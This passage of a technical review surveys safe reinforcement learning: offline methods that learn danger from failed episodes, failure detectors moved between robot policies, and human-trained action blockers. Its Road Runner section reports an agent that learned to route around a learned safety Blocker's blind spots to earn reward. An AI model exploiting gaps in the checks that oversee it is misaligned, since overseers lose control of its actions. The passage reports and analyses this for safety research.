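In *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), an agent imitated the episodes that remained after this filtering. On a task that limits a four-legged robot's speed, the average cost fell from 175 to 6, below the limit of 20, and the reward barely changed. On a task where a simulated car drives to a series of goals, the cost fell from 38 to 16, below the limit of 25, but the reward fell by 38%. Chemingui and colleagues found that agents imitating only safe episodes exceeded a stricter limit of 5 on seven of eight tasks. Even with the filter, small deviations can carry the agent into danger, which is the usual weakness of copying only successes.

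### Which step caused the failure?

The filter needs only a label for each unsafe episode, but a danger model needs labels for the unsafe steps within it. Suppose a delivery ends in a fall after 300 steps. A person can mark the episode as failed in seconds, but that label covers leaving the dock and crossing the lobby as well as turning toward the stairs. If engineers label all 300 steps as dangerous, the model learns that leaving the dock is dangerous. If they label only the last step, they may miss the earlier mistake that made the fall unavoidable.

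Comparing good and bad episodes can help identify which steps are to blame, because a step that is equally common in both can't explain the difference between them. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) applies this idea to a small set of bad episodes and a larger unlabelled set that mixes good and bad. Neither set records the reward or cost of individual steps, so *SafeMIL* trains a network $\hat{c}(s,a)$ to estimate a cost between 0 and 1 for each step.

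SafeMIL uses multiple instance learning, in which labels belong to groups of items, called bags, and not to the items themselves. Each bag $B$ holds $K$ episodes, and its score is their average discounted cost:

$$\text{Score}(B)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\hat{c}(s_t,a_t).$$

Each training step draws one bag from the bad episodes and one from the unlabelled episodes, then adjusts the network to score the bad bag higher. Turning toward the stairs is more common in the bad bag, so giving that turn a higher score widens the gap between the two bags. Doing the same for leaving the dock barely changes the gap, because it adds about the same amount to both bags' scores.

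The comparison can mislead if the unlabelled bag contains only bad episodes. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled episodes are good, the chance that the bag has at least one good episode is $1-(1-\alpha)^K$, where $K$ is the number of episodes in the bag. With 10% good episodes, that chance is 10% for a single episode, 81% for a bag of 16 and almost 100% for a bag of 128. The argument assumes that all bad episodes are similarly bad, because one disastrous unlabelled episode could otherwise outweigh several good ones. In practice, the researchers filled their bags with 128 fragments of five or ten steps, which take less computation to process than whole episodes.

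The agent then imitates the unlabelled episodes, giving each a weight of $e^{-\hat{C}/\beta}$, where $\hat{C}$ is its estimated total cost. At the researchers' setting of $\beta=0.5$, an episode with an estimated cost of 1 counts about 14% as much as one with a cost of 0. The agent copies only recorded actions, so it never needs to score unrecorded ones, but it also can't learn an escape that no source agent used. The estimated costs are based on correlation, so if every recorded fall happened in the evening, the network could attribute the cost to dim light instead of whatever caused the falls.

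### SafeMIL and OSIL in tests

Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six DSRL tasks. In three, a simulated walking or swimming robot had to move fast without breaking a speed limit. In the other three, a simple robot had to navigate without entering forbidden areas or touching obstacles. Each task came with 50 bad episodes and 200 unlabelled ones. All had fairly high rewards, but the bad episodes came from the quarter of the benchmark's data with the most safety violations, and the good ones came from the quarter with the fewest.

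The researchers compared SafeMIL with plain imitation of the unlabelled data and with three methods that weight the data differently: SafeDICE, DWBC-NU and T-REX-WBC. The table shows each policy's average cost relative to COptiDICE, which had access to the true rewards and costs. Positive numbers mean a higher cost.

| Task | Plain imitation | Best of the three weighted methods | SafeMIL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
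| Walker2d, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Point-Circle2 | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Point-Goal1 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Point-Button1 | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 |

In the speed tasks, SafeMIL removed 89% to 98% of the excess cost of plain imitation and kept most of the reward. Its navigation results were weaker. In Point-Circle2, its excess cost was eight times that of T-REX-WBC, and in Point-Button1 it was no safer than plain imitation. The researchers' headline figure of a 3.7-fold improvement over the best baseline is the median of six ratios, two of which favour a baseline.

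A score of zero in this table also doesn't mark a safety limit. In Point-Button1, even plain imitation of mixed data incurred a lower cost than COptiDICE, which suggests that the reference policy was rather unsafe there. SafeMIL did best on the speed tasks, where the dangerous step is easy to find because the cost arises at the moment the robot moves too fast. These results don't show whether the method could find a wrong turn made a hundred steps before a fall.

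The same researchers addressed part of this problem in a second method. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, again learn step costs by comparing bad and unlabelled episodes, but they allow the unlabelled episodes to have any level of cost. They also train the network to represent neighbouring steps similarly. OSIL then feeds the learned costs to a critic, which carries them back to earlier decisions. The policy minimises

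$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big].$$

The first term rewards imitation of the unlabelled data, and the second penalises the long-term cost that the critic predicts from the start of an episode. The weight $\alpha$ grows when the policy's actions appear to have a higher cost than the recorded ones. The researchers justify imitation with a mathematical bound showing that if the recorded episodes earn high rewards, a policy that stays close to them can't lose much reward. Unlike SafeMIL, OSIL uses its critic to evaluate the policy's own actions, some of which may not be in the dataset. Imitation limits how far the policy departs from the data, but nothing in OSIL is designed to raise the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions.

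On the same six tasks, OSIL's overall cost result was nearly 2.8 times better than that of the best baseline. This figure can't be used to rank OSIL against SafeMIL, because Burnwal and colleagues did not include SafeMIL in the comparison and scaled costs differently in the two studies.

They also tested OSIL with 50, 20, 10 and 5 bad episodes in Point-Circle2. Safety declined gradually as the number fell, which they attribute to poorer coverage of bad behaviour, but OSIL beat the baselines in every case. A few failures can therefore be useful if there is also a large record of competent behaviour. The researchers name OSIL's dependence on that record as its key limitation.

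### Which methods stay within their safety limits?

The full DSRL benchmark has 38 tasks, which *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups into robot control, navigation and autonomous driving. Researchers usually divide a policy's average cost per episode by the cost limit and call the policy safe if the result is at most 1. Chemingui and colleagues compared nine methods on eight of the tasks with a cost limit of 5. The table shows how many tasks each method completed within the limit and its average reward across all eight, scaled so that 1 is the reference maximum return.

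| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| O3SRL | 8 of 8 | 0.51 |
| CAPS | 6 of 8 | 0.43 |
| FISOR | 6 of 8 | 0.37 |
| CPQ | 5 of 8 | 0.30 |
| CCAC | 4 of 8 | 0.59 |
| CDT | 2 of 8 | 0.61 |
| Imitation of safe episodes | 1 of 8 | 0.46 |
| BEAR-Lag | 1 of 8 | 0.46 |
| COptiDICE | 1 of 8 | 0.55 |

Even FISOR, which uses reachability to aim for zero violations, exceeded the limit twice. COptiDICE, the reference in the SafeMIL experiments, exceeded it on seven tasks, but SafeMIL used different tasks.

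O3SRL, the method that Chemingui and colleagues propose, turns the problem into ordinary offline learning by subtracting a price for danger from the reward. If a step earns reward $r$ and incurs cost $c$, and the limit is $\kappa$, the agent learns from

$$r' = r-\lambda\big(c-(1-\gamma)\kappa\big).$$

If the penalty weight $\lambda$ is too low, the agent accepts too much danger, and if it is too high, the agent gives up reward needlessly. Other methods set the weight by estimating the current policy's total cost from the dataset, but these estimates are unreliable. O3SRL instead switches between five fixed weights during training and favours those at which the current policy scores worst. A policy that exceeds the limit therefore tends to be trained with a high weight.

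Its perfect record is an average over three training runs. In a task where a drone flies between two boundaries, the mean cost was 0.68 and the standard deviation was 1.18. Costs can't be negative, so three runs can produce those figures only if two had costs near zero and the third had a cost about twice the limit. Someone who deployed a policy from a single run could have picked the one that exceeded the limit.

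Broader tests also show methods exceeding their cost limits. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its method, CORSDICE, was the only one tested that consistently met the limits across all three simulators in DSRL. *DexDICE* (2026) reports that its method, which learns from ten high-reward episodes, ten safe ones and the full dataset, met the limit on 31 of 38 tasks in a revised version of the benchmark. Its average cost was within the limit for each simulator, so the averages alone would have hidden the seven tasks where it failed.

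The limits vary between studies. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses 10 for one simulator and 5 for the other two, while *Certified Safety Curation* uses 20 and 25. The first paper also notes that an average cost per episode doesn't show that every step was safe.

*Certified Safety Curation* sets a stricter standard by requiring its method to either give a statistical guarantee or state explicitly that it gives none. The method certified four of fifteen tasks. For the other eleven, it returned a conservative selection of training data with an explicit notice that it gave no guarantee. Though less impressive than a high score, this result is more useful to someone deciding whether to turn on a robot.

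### Steering large robot policies away from failure

The benchmark's datasets contain unsafe behaviour, but many of the datasets used to train large robot policies contain little of it. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey of robot training data, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that most datasets are strongly biased toward successful demonstrations, and that failed and near-failed episodes are "frequently discarded or only coarsely labeled". They want future datasets to record when a failure began, what caused it, and whether the robot recovered. Such records would also ease the problem that SafeMIL and OSIL try to solve by inference.

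In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) collect the missing failures by running $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot, on a task. They keep the failed episodes and use a motion planner to produce corrected versions of some of them. They then give the model two action generators, which share the network that processes images and language. One learns only from successful episodes, including the corrected ones, and the other learns only from failures.

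Such generators start with random numbers and refine them in several steps into a sequence of movements. In the diffusion version of the method, each generator predicts at every step which part of the numbers is noise to remove. The system combines the two predictions as

$$\epsilon^{*}=\epsilon_{\text{success}}-\lambda\,\epsilon_{\text{failure}},\qquad \lambda=\alpha\,(1-\cos\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. When an arm first reaches for a cube, successful and failed attempts look much the same. The angle is then close to zero, so $\lambda$ is too, and the success generator acts almost alone. If the predictions later diverge, for instance because the grip is slipping, $\lambda$ grows and pushes the movement away from the failed pattern. The best setting in the researchers' tests was $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=5$, success on a cube-stacking task fell from 84.7% to 76.0%, so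 too strong a push can spoil good actions.

For the main simulated test, Zheng and colleagues trained on 1,500 successful, 1,000 corrected and 1,500 failed episodes. They ran each version of the policy 150 times per task. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | Successes only | With corrected failures | With fixed steering | With adaptive steering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
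| Stack cubes | 71.3 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 84.7 |
| Lift a peg upright | 70.7 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 90.7 |
| Pull a cube to a target | 60.0 | 92.0 | 94.7 | 98.0 |
| Bowl on plate, spoon on bowl | 38.6 | 45.3 | 49.3 | 56.7 |
| Can and banana on plates | 39.3 | 56.0 | 59.3 | 71.3 |

Average success rose from 56% to 80%. Corrected failures account for 14 of those 24 percentage points by giving the policy more examples of what to do, and steering away from raw failures accounts for the other 10. In a separate experiment without any corrected episodes, steering still raised success on the bowl-and-spoon task from 38.6% to 50.7%. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, the full method scored 98.4%. The published score for $\pi_{0.5}$ was already 96.9%, which left little room for improvement.

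The researchers also tried the method on a physical arm that had to pick up a yellow cube. They trained the model on 50 successful or corrected episodes and 50 failures. The same trained model succeeded in half of its attempts with steering switched off and in 92% with it switched on. The comparison isolates steering's effect well, but it covers only one task and five starting positions of the cube.

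These percentages measure task completion rather than safety, so leaving a cube on the table and throwing it across the room each count as one failure. The steering formula also does not limit the probability of a dangerous movement. The policy learned from its own earlier failures, which were therefore close to the mistakes it was likely to repeat.

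## Does a danger model trained on one agent protect a different agent?

An agent gradually becomes a different agent as it trains. After a million steps, its policy may have little in common with the one that suffered its early failures, even though the task, environment and body are the same. The simplest test of whether knowledge of danger survives a change of policy is therefore whether an agent retains what it learned from its own early failures, and neural networks often fail this test.

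### Why agents repeat failures they have forgotten

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action. A DQN trains on random samples from a replay buffer, which stores its recent experience. If the buffer holds the latest million steps and the delivery robot last fell down the stairs two million steps ago, none of the stored examples includes a penalty for driving off the edge, however large the original penalty was. Keeping every step only delays the problem, because a robot that has stopped falling adds only safe steps, and the falls make up an ever smaller share of the data. As the network adjusts to other situations, its estimates for the stairs drift until the robot tries the stairs again.

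Adventure Seeker is a toy problem designed to isolate this effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 left or right each turn, with some random noise. The reward equals the position, so it rises toward the right, but passing either end is fatal. The solution is to move left above a certain point. The DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into moving right every time. Once the falls have left the data, the remaining examples show only that reward increases to the right.

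### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, which they first published in 2016, is to give the agent a second network with its own memory. When the agent reaches a catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last $k$ states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The second network, called the fear model, always trains on equal numbers of examples from the two buffers, so the share of dangerous examples can't shrink. Its output $F(s)$, between 0 and 1, lowers the target that the DQN learns from:

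$$y = r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s').$$

Here $Q$ estimates future reward, not danger, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. The fear radius $k$ determines how early the warning comes. A radius of five steps was enough in Adventure Seeker, where every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, some agents with that radius survived for millions of steps, but others kept failing because the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. The researchers settled on a radius of 20. They also tried showing the DQN its past catastrophes more often, which did not help.

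If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time in the danger zone, an accurate fear model provably lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the setting for the Atari games, and $\epsilon=0.02$, the loss is at most 0.01. With $\lambda=40$, the setting for Adventure Seeker, and the same $\epsilon$, the bound is 0.8, a weak guarantee when the average reward cannot exceed 1.

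The penalty also doesn't prevent an agent from taking dangerous actions. In the Atari game Asteroids, agents with a fear model scored higher and lost fewer lives than agents without one. In Seaquest, they scored higher but lost about as many lives. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the Seaquest agents had found a way to trade lives for points.

Recent systems still rely on keeping old failures. *FAITH* (2026) trains its task policy only on fresh experience but keeps earlier unsafe and nearly unsafe transitions in its safety critic's training data, so the critic doesn't forget them as the policy changes.

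Intrinsic fear can't prevent an agent's first failures, because the fear model learns from them. But the fear model is a separate network, so engineers could attach it to another agent.

### Training a Blocker

Saunders and colleagues did this with the Blocker, the classifier they trained on their overseers' decisions. Two of the researchers were the overseers, and the games were slowed down so that they could react. The catastrophes were letting the paddle stray too low in Pong, shooting the barriers that protect the player in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, usually by touching the coyote that chases the player. When the overseers had finished, the Blocker took over and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

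The Blocker scores each proposed action and rejects those that score above a threshold. Since a missed catastrophe was much worse than a false alarm, the researchers recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the game. In Pong, "up" replaced every rejected action. In Space Invaders, the replacement was the same movement without firing. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again, and the Blocker always left it at least one action. The agent also received a penalty for each rejected attempt, which gave it a reason to stop trying such actions.

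The agents in Pong and Space Invaders learned to play well without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames without oversight to one every 10,000 with it.

The Pong agent never became safe enough to do without the Blocker. Even after mastering the game, it proposed a catastrophic action in about one episode in 80. The researchers tested whether the random choices in its policy were to blame by making it always take its preferred action, but the rate rose to about one in 13. It fell to zero only when they also stopped the agent from learning. During normal training, the policy's probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten, which suggests that the agent was forgetting what it had learned. The Blocker could not forget in this way because its training had ended.

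### Why the Blocker transferred in Pong

The Pong Blocker had learned from an agent trained with the A3C algorithm. Saunders and colleagues attached it to A3C agents with different network designs and settings, to an agent trained with a different algorithm, Double DQN, and to an A3C agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the danger zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game.

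The Blocker did transfer between learners, but Pong made this easy. The paddle's position and the proposed action determine whether the next move is catastrophic, and the Blocker receives both. Moving up always averts the danger. The correct label is therefore the same for every agent, whatever it does afterwards. A different agent can only change which states come up, and there are few of them because the paddle moves along a single line. The Blocker needed only 120 labelled catastrophes and a tiny network with four filters in each of its two image-processing layers.

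Even with a rule this simple, the source agent can leave gaps in the training data, as happened in Space Invaders. The agent starts at the left of the screen. After the overseer stopped it from shooting the left barrier, it spent many episodes to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. The data therefore contained no attempts to shoot the middle and right barriers, and the researchers estimated that collecting them would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right. Without that change, the Blocker would have had no relevant examples for a receiving agent that preferred the right side.

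### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

Catastrophes in Road Runner look more varied, and the game rewards some of them. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent found another form, in which it moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. The death rate then rose almost to the level without oversight, presumably because the Blocker failed to recognise the danger in a position unlike its training examples.

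The agent didn't need to know about the Blocker. It tried actions at random, and those that got through and earned points became more frequent. Suppose a danger model misses one in a thousand dangerous situations. An agent that meets these situations at random will rarely meet the missed one, but an agent that learns it can earn extra reward there will keep going back. The same danger model can therefore allow almost no failures by one agent and frequent failures by another. For the delivery robot, the missed situation might be a shortcut across the landing that the danger model fails to recognise when the lights are off.

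The Pong agent that had been rewarded for entering the danger zone also sought out danger, but the Blocker had no errors for it to find. Its failure to get through is good evidence about that Blocker, but much weaker evidence about danger models in general, which will usually have errors.

After the failure in Road Runner, the researchers went through the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the Blocker. This removed 95% of the remaining deaths, lowering the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. But the correction depended on someone noticing the problem, and the agent kept dying until then.

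### Earlier warnings depend more on the source agent

In all three games, the player could avoid the chosen catastrophe at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong did not meet this condition. To label that failure, the overseer would have to predict how the rest of the rally would likely go, and a strong player may save a ball that a weak player will miss. The same move would then need different labels for different agents, much as the safety critic's score for the corridor depended on what the robot would do next.

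Cart-Pole shows why engineers can't always avoid this problem by waiting until the danger is obvious. Five steps before the pole falls, almost any policy will fail, so a warning applies to nearly every agent but comes too late to help. Twenty steps before, there is still time to act, but a skilled agent may not be in danger. A warning early enough to help is therefore more likely to reflect the habits of the agent that supplied the data. The perfect result in Pong doesn't test this, because a single move up was always enough.

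### Reckless and careful source agents

A reckless beginner is a productive source of examples. In Pong, the overseer spent about 0.8 seconds on each observation, and one in 166 observations was a catastrophic attempt. Collecting 120 of them took

$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 16{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or a little under four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophic attempt. Had the researchers started with an agent that careful, the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. A fleet of mature, cautious robots would similarly be a slow source of labels for a simple danger.

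*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) compared two kinds of source agent in a small grid world where the agent must cross an island without stepping into water. One learned directly from rewards. The other learned to predict the effects of its actions, used those predictions to compare random sequences of moves, and took the first move of the best sequence. A person blocked both agents from entering the water, and a separate blocker learned from each agent.

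Averaged over all four dataset sizes, the blocker trained on the planning agent's data caught 98% of the dangerous actions in a test set, and the other blocker caught 98.5%. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that the planning agent's data give a higher catch rate on average. The planning agent's blocker caught more with 1,000 labelled steps (100% against 96%) but fewer with 750 (92% against 100%). The planning agent's data did reduce false alarms at every size. With 2,000 steps, all of its blocker's warnings were correct, compared with 78% for the other.

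Blockers with high catch rates in testing still let many dangerous actions through. A learner using a standard policy-gradient method entered the water 188 times without a blocker and 157 times with one trained on 1,000 steps. If that blocker had missed only 4% of the 188 attempts, the learner would have entered the water about eight times. For a learner that started with the planning method, a blocker reduced the count from 100 to 22, still far more than expected from the test scores. Prakash and colleagues did not determine why. The learners may have reached situations that were rare in the test set, or they may have repeated the few actions the blocker missed.

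### Detectors for robot policies in 2026

Several studies from 2026 trained a failure detector on one robot policy and applied it to another. They define failure as not completing a task, so most of the failures are harmless in themselves. They test whether the detector's alarms are correct but don't let the alarms stop the robot.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on camera images from successful and failed episodes. A second network predicts how the detector's internal description of the scene will change after the robot's next proposed actions, so the system can score the expected result before the robot moves. The system does not need access to the policy's internal workings, so it is easy to attach to a different policy. The researchers attached it to two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$, on ten simulated tasks.

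The researchers' main score rewards early detection of failures and penalises false alarms on successful episodes. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.5. When they tested the system on $\pi_0$, it scored 0.780 after training on data from $\pi_0$ and 0.746 after training on data from OpenVLA. On OpenVLA, it scored 0.701 with OpenVLA's own data and 0.629 with data from $\pi_0$. Training on the other policy's data therefore reduced the gain over 0.5 by about 12% on $\pi_0$ and 36% on OpenVLA.

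In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a larger asymmetry on a physical robot arm. The three policies they used were $\pi_{0.5}$, SmolVLA (a smaller vision-language-action model) and ACT (which learns by imitation). The table gives the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen failed episode higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Policy that supplied the data | Policy tested | Score after transfer | Score with the tested policy's own data |
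|---|---|---:|---:|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | ACT | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SmolVLA | ACT | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | SmolVLA | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| ACT | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.56 | 0.87 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the detector trained on ACT misclassifies recoveries as failures. In one task, the robot has to pick up a toy lion and then a banana. ACT may fail after missing the lion, whereas $\pi_{0.5}$ may pick up the banana and then go back for the lion. In ACT's data, a missed lion would nearly always mean a failed episode, so a detector trained on that data would flag a policy as failing when it can still recover. This is the pessimism that comes from training on a less capable agent, here with physical robots.

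The explanation fits the last row of the table well but not the third. If the broader behaviour of $\pi_{0.5}$ were all that mattered, its data should also have worked well for SmolVLA. Alternatively, ACT's failures may be easy to spot, since detectors trained on either of the other policies recognised them about as well as one trained on ACT itself.

*ActProbe* (2026) looks for signs of trouble in the robot's planned movements, such as a new plan that contradicts the previous one, and doesn't use the camera images. Its detector was trained on GR00T, another general robot policy, and then tested on $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulated kitchens. Using only the first quarter of each episode, it scored between 0.58 and 0.70 across six groups of tasks, on the same scale as the table. A detector trained on $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 0.70 on tasks it had seen in training. Hesitant or contradictory planning may therefore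 be a warning sign in more than one policy, but at this accuracy many alarms would be wrong.

The receiving policy wasn't learning during these transfer tests, so it couldn't find the detector's errors as the Road Runner agent did. In a separate *ActProbe* experiment, GR00T practised a task while the detector ended episodes that seemed likely to fail. The policy reached the same final success rate with 2.9 times fewer practice steps. However, the detector had learned from GR00T itself, so the experiment didn't test transfer to a different agent, and it measured task success rather than harm avoided.

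## Does it still work when the task or the dynamics change?

In the previous section, the receiving agent had a different policy but the same task and surroundings. A new task and new dynamics damage a safety critic in different ways. A new task can take the delivery robot to places that the recordings barely cover. New dynamics, such as a freshly polished floor, leave the robot in familiar places but change the results of its actions.

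### A harder task with an old critic

In SQRL, Srinivasan and colleagues first have the agent learn a policy and a safety critic together on an easier task, somewhere failures are tolerable, such as a simulator. The agent then takes both to the harder task. The states, actions and definition of failure have to stay the same, but the reward, dynamics and starting positions can change. The critic never uses the reward, so its score does not refer directly to the old task.

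The score depends on how the agent will behave next, as the corridor example showed. Srinivasan and colleagues want the score to describe an agent restricted by the critic, so they already have the critic restrict the agent during the easier task. But an agent that stays well away from danger never learns where danger begins. During the easier task, they therefore choose actions that score just below the risk threshold, which concentrates the data near the boundary.

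The code's one departure from the theory is that it draws the next action from the unrestricted policy when calculating the critic's targets. It does so because the restricted policy started out so pessimistic that it rejected most safe actions. The resulting critic evaluates a less careful agent than the one it protects, which should make it err toward caution.

On the new task, the critic rejects sampled actions that score above the threshold. If it rejects all of them, the agent takes the one with the lowest score. In the tests, taking the lowest-scoring action usually steadied the robot but limited the reward it could still earn in that episode. The default threshold was 0.1 and the default discount was 0.7, so an exact critic would reject an action that leads to certain failure in six steps (a score of 0.12) but not in seven (0.08). Six steps is a small part of a walking episode, which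 lasted 500 steps.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran three kinds of simulated test. In the navigation task, an agent with unsteady movements could take a narrow bridge between two lava pits or go the long way round. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second then had to walk at 0.4. A five-fingered hand that had practised turning a cube 90 degrees then had to turn it 135 degrees without dropping it.

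With SQRL, the agent fell into the lava in 1% of navigation episodes while learning, and the walking robot fell about 5% of the time. A walking robot without a safety critic fell roughly three times as often, although it had gone through the same two training phases, so extra practice can't explain the difference. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but the agent without a critic became better at the task. The researchers describe SQRL as overly cautious there. A larger turn may require grips that were risky when the hand was practising small turns, and the critic would still reject them.

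The agent in these tests also kept its old policy, so the tests don't show how much the danger knowledge helps on its own. In one experiment in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), an agent received only a learned description of which situations are safe and learned a new policy from scratch. It came within its safety limit sooner than an agent that also had to learn the description, whether or not the description was updated during the new task. The source task was pressing buttons and the new one was reaching a goal. Transfer in this direction is favourable because the button task has moving obstacles as well as fixed ones.

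### What the guarantee assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent tries on the new task stays within the risk limit $\epsilon$, provided that four assumptions hold:

1. The critic's score is exact for every state and action the agent has experienced.
2. An action that can lead straight into a failure does so with a probability above $\epsilon$.
3. The earlier data cover all the states and actions the agent meets on the new task.
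4. In every state that isn't a failure, some action can lead to another state that isn't a failure.

They make these assumptions for the proof and don't claim that their experiments satisfy them. The last assumption fails for a delivery robot that is already sliding over the top step, because no action can keep it from falling.

The assumption about probabilities excludes small risks, which can add up. Suppose each step along a wet landing carries a 4% chance of a fall. With a discount of 0.7, the exact score is

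$$\frac{0.7\times 0.04}{1-0.7\times 0.96}\approx 0.085,$$

which passes a threshold of 0.1 at every step. Over 20 steps, though, the robot falls with a probability of 56%. The guarantee limits the discounted risk, and people usually care about the undiscounted one.

Coverage is the most fragile of the four because it depends on where the new task will lead the agent, which nobody knows until the agent has learned the task. Engineers can train a critic for longer or pick a task without small risks, but a robot that has to walk a third faster must spend time at speeds that were rare or absent in its practice. As the robot gets better at the task, it moves outside the critic's training data, where the critic can only extrapolate. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the handling of such unfamiliar inputs to future work.

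Changed dynamics can break the guarantee even with perfect coverage. If the data contain thousands of safe stops near the stairs, the critic's score for braking there is still an average over outcomes on the old floor, and it may be wrong for a polished one. Srinivasan and colleagues report that SQRL still worked when they raised the friction under the walking robot's feet by 25%, but this is evidence about only one modest change.

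### Learning skills from safe and unsafe episodes

SQRL also keeps the same definition of failure across tasks. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) argues that a robot needs to infer what counts as dangerous in its current task from experience with many other tasks. In a kitchen, for example, a robot can safely drop a sponge but not an iron pot full of boiling water.

SAFER builds on methods that learn reusable skills. In these methods, a generator network turns a short list of numbers into an arm movement that suits the current camera image. On a new task, the reinforcement learning agent chooses these numbers instead of motor commands, so even its first random choices produce purposeful reaches. Earlier methods such as PARROT trained the generator only on good episodes, which doesn't specifically teach it to make bad movements unlikely. Slack and colleagues found that PARROT's generator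 gave high probabilities to unsafe movements in data it had not trained on.

SAFER therefore trains on both kinds of episode. The main part of what it maximises is

$$\log p(a_{\text{safe}}\mid s,c)-\lambda \log p(a_{\text{unsafe}}\mid s,c),$$

which makes safe recorded actions more probable and unsafe ones less probable. The extra input $c$ is a summary of the danger in the current task, which another network infers from the last few images. It can, for instance, retain the position of an obstacle that the arm now hides from the camera. The researchers then narrow the range of numbers the agent may choose until at most 15% of the recorded actions within that range are unsafe.

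The test tasks imitate the children's game Operation. A simulated arm has to lift an object out of a box without touching the box. Slack and colleagues built 40 such tasks and evaluated SAFER on six of the harder ones, with 50,000 steps of practice each. The table compares SAFER with PARROT and with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained from scratch.

| Task | Success, PARROT (%) | Success, SAFER (%) | Violations, SAC | Violations, PARROT | Violations, SAFER |
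|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 2,045 | 6,332 | 610 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 87.4 | 876 | 307 | 51 |
| 3 | 25.7 | 89.3 | 1,055 | 13 | 10 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 28.1 | 2,736 | 541 | 455 |
| 5 | 33.9 | 54.4 | 2,188 | 2,414 | 1,707 |
| 6 | 6.3 | 83.3 | 756 | 932 | 7 |

SAFER had the fewest violations and the most successes on every task, so it didn't stay safe by doing nothing. Across all six tasks it had 73% fewer violations than PARROT. Task 1 accounts for most of that difference, and without it the reduction is 47%. On tasks 3 and 4 the gap is small compared with the variation between runs.

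The unsafe examples were not enough by themselves. When the researchers removed the danger summary $c$ but kept the rest of the training objective, success never rose above 10% on the two tasks they tried. The results suggest that the summary helps an agent transfer what it has learned between boxes of different shapes. The experiments don't test transfer from sponges to pots, because touching the box was the violation in all 40 tasks.

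SAFER's agent also gets no violation labels on the new task, only a signal for success. If the generator has learned to classify danger incorrectly, later training doesn't correct it. Slack and colleagues say a critical limitation is that SAFER needs a large, well-labelled dataset that includes unsafe episodes.

### Starting from a critic that adapts quickly

Recordings from environments with different dynamics can contradict each other. Suppose half of the delivery robots in a dataset had good brakes and half had worn ones. Braking at 80 centimetres was safe for the first group and ended in a fall for the second. A critic trained on the combined data, with no information about the brakes, would give this action an intermediate score that is wrong for every robot.

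MESA, the method of Luo and colleagues, uses meta-learning, which means training a model so that it can later learn something new from little data. For each source environment $i$, let $L_i(\psi)$ be the critic's error on the recordings from that environment, where $\psi$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. Ordinary training on pooled data looks for the $\psi$ with the lowest total error. MESA looks for the $\psi$ with the lowest total error after one more training step of size $\alpha$ in each environment:

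$$\min_{\psi}\;\sum_i L_i\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla L_i(\psi)\big).$$

The solution is a starting point from which a small correction gives a good critic for each environment, even if it is not itself a good critic for any of them. In the braking example, a few recorded stops could be enough to shift the whole danger zone, not just the scores at the recorded positions.

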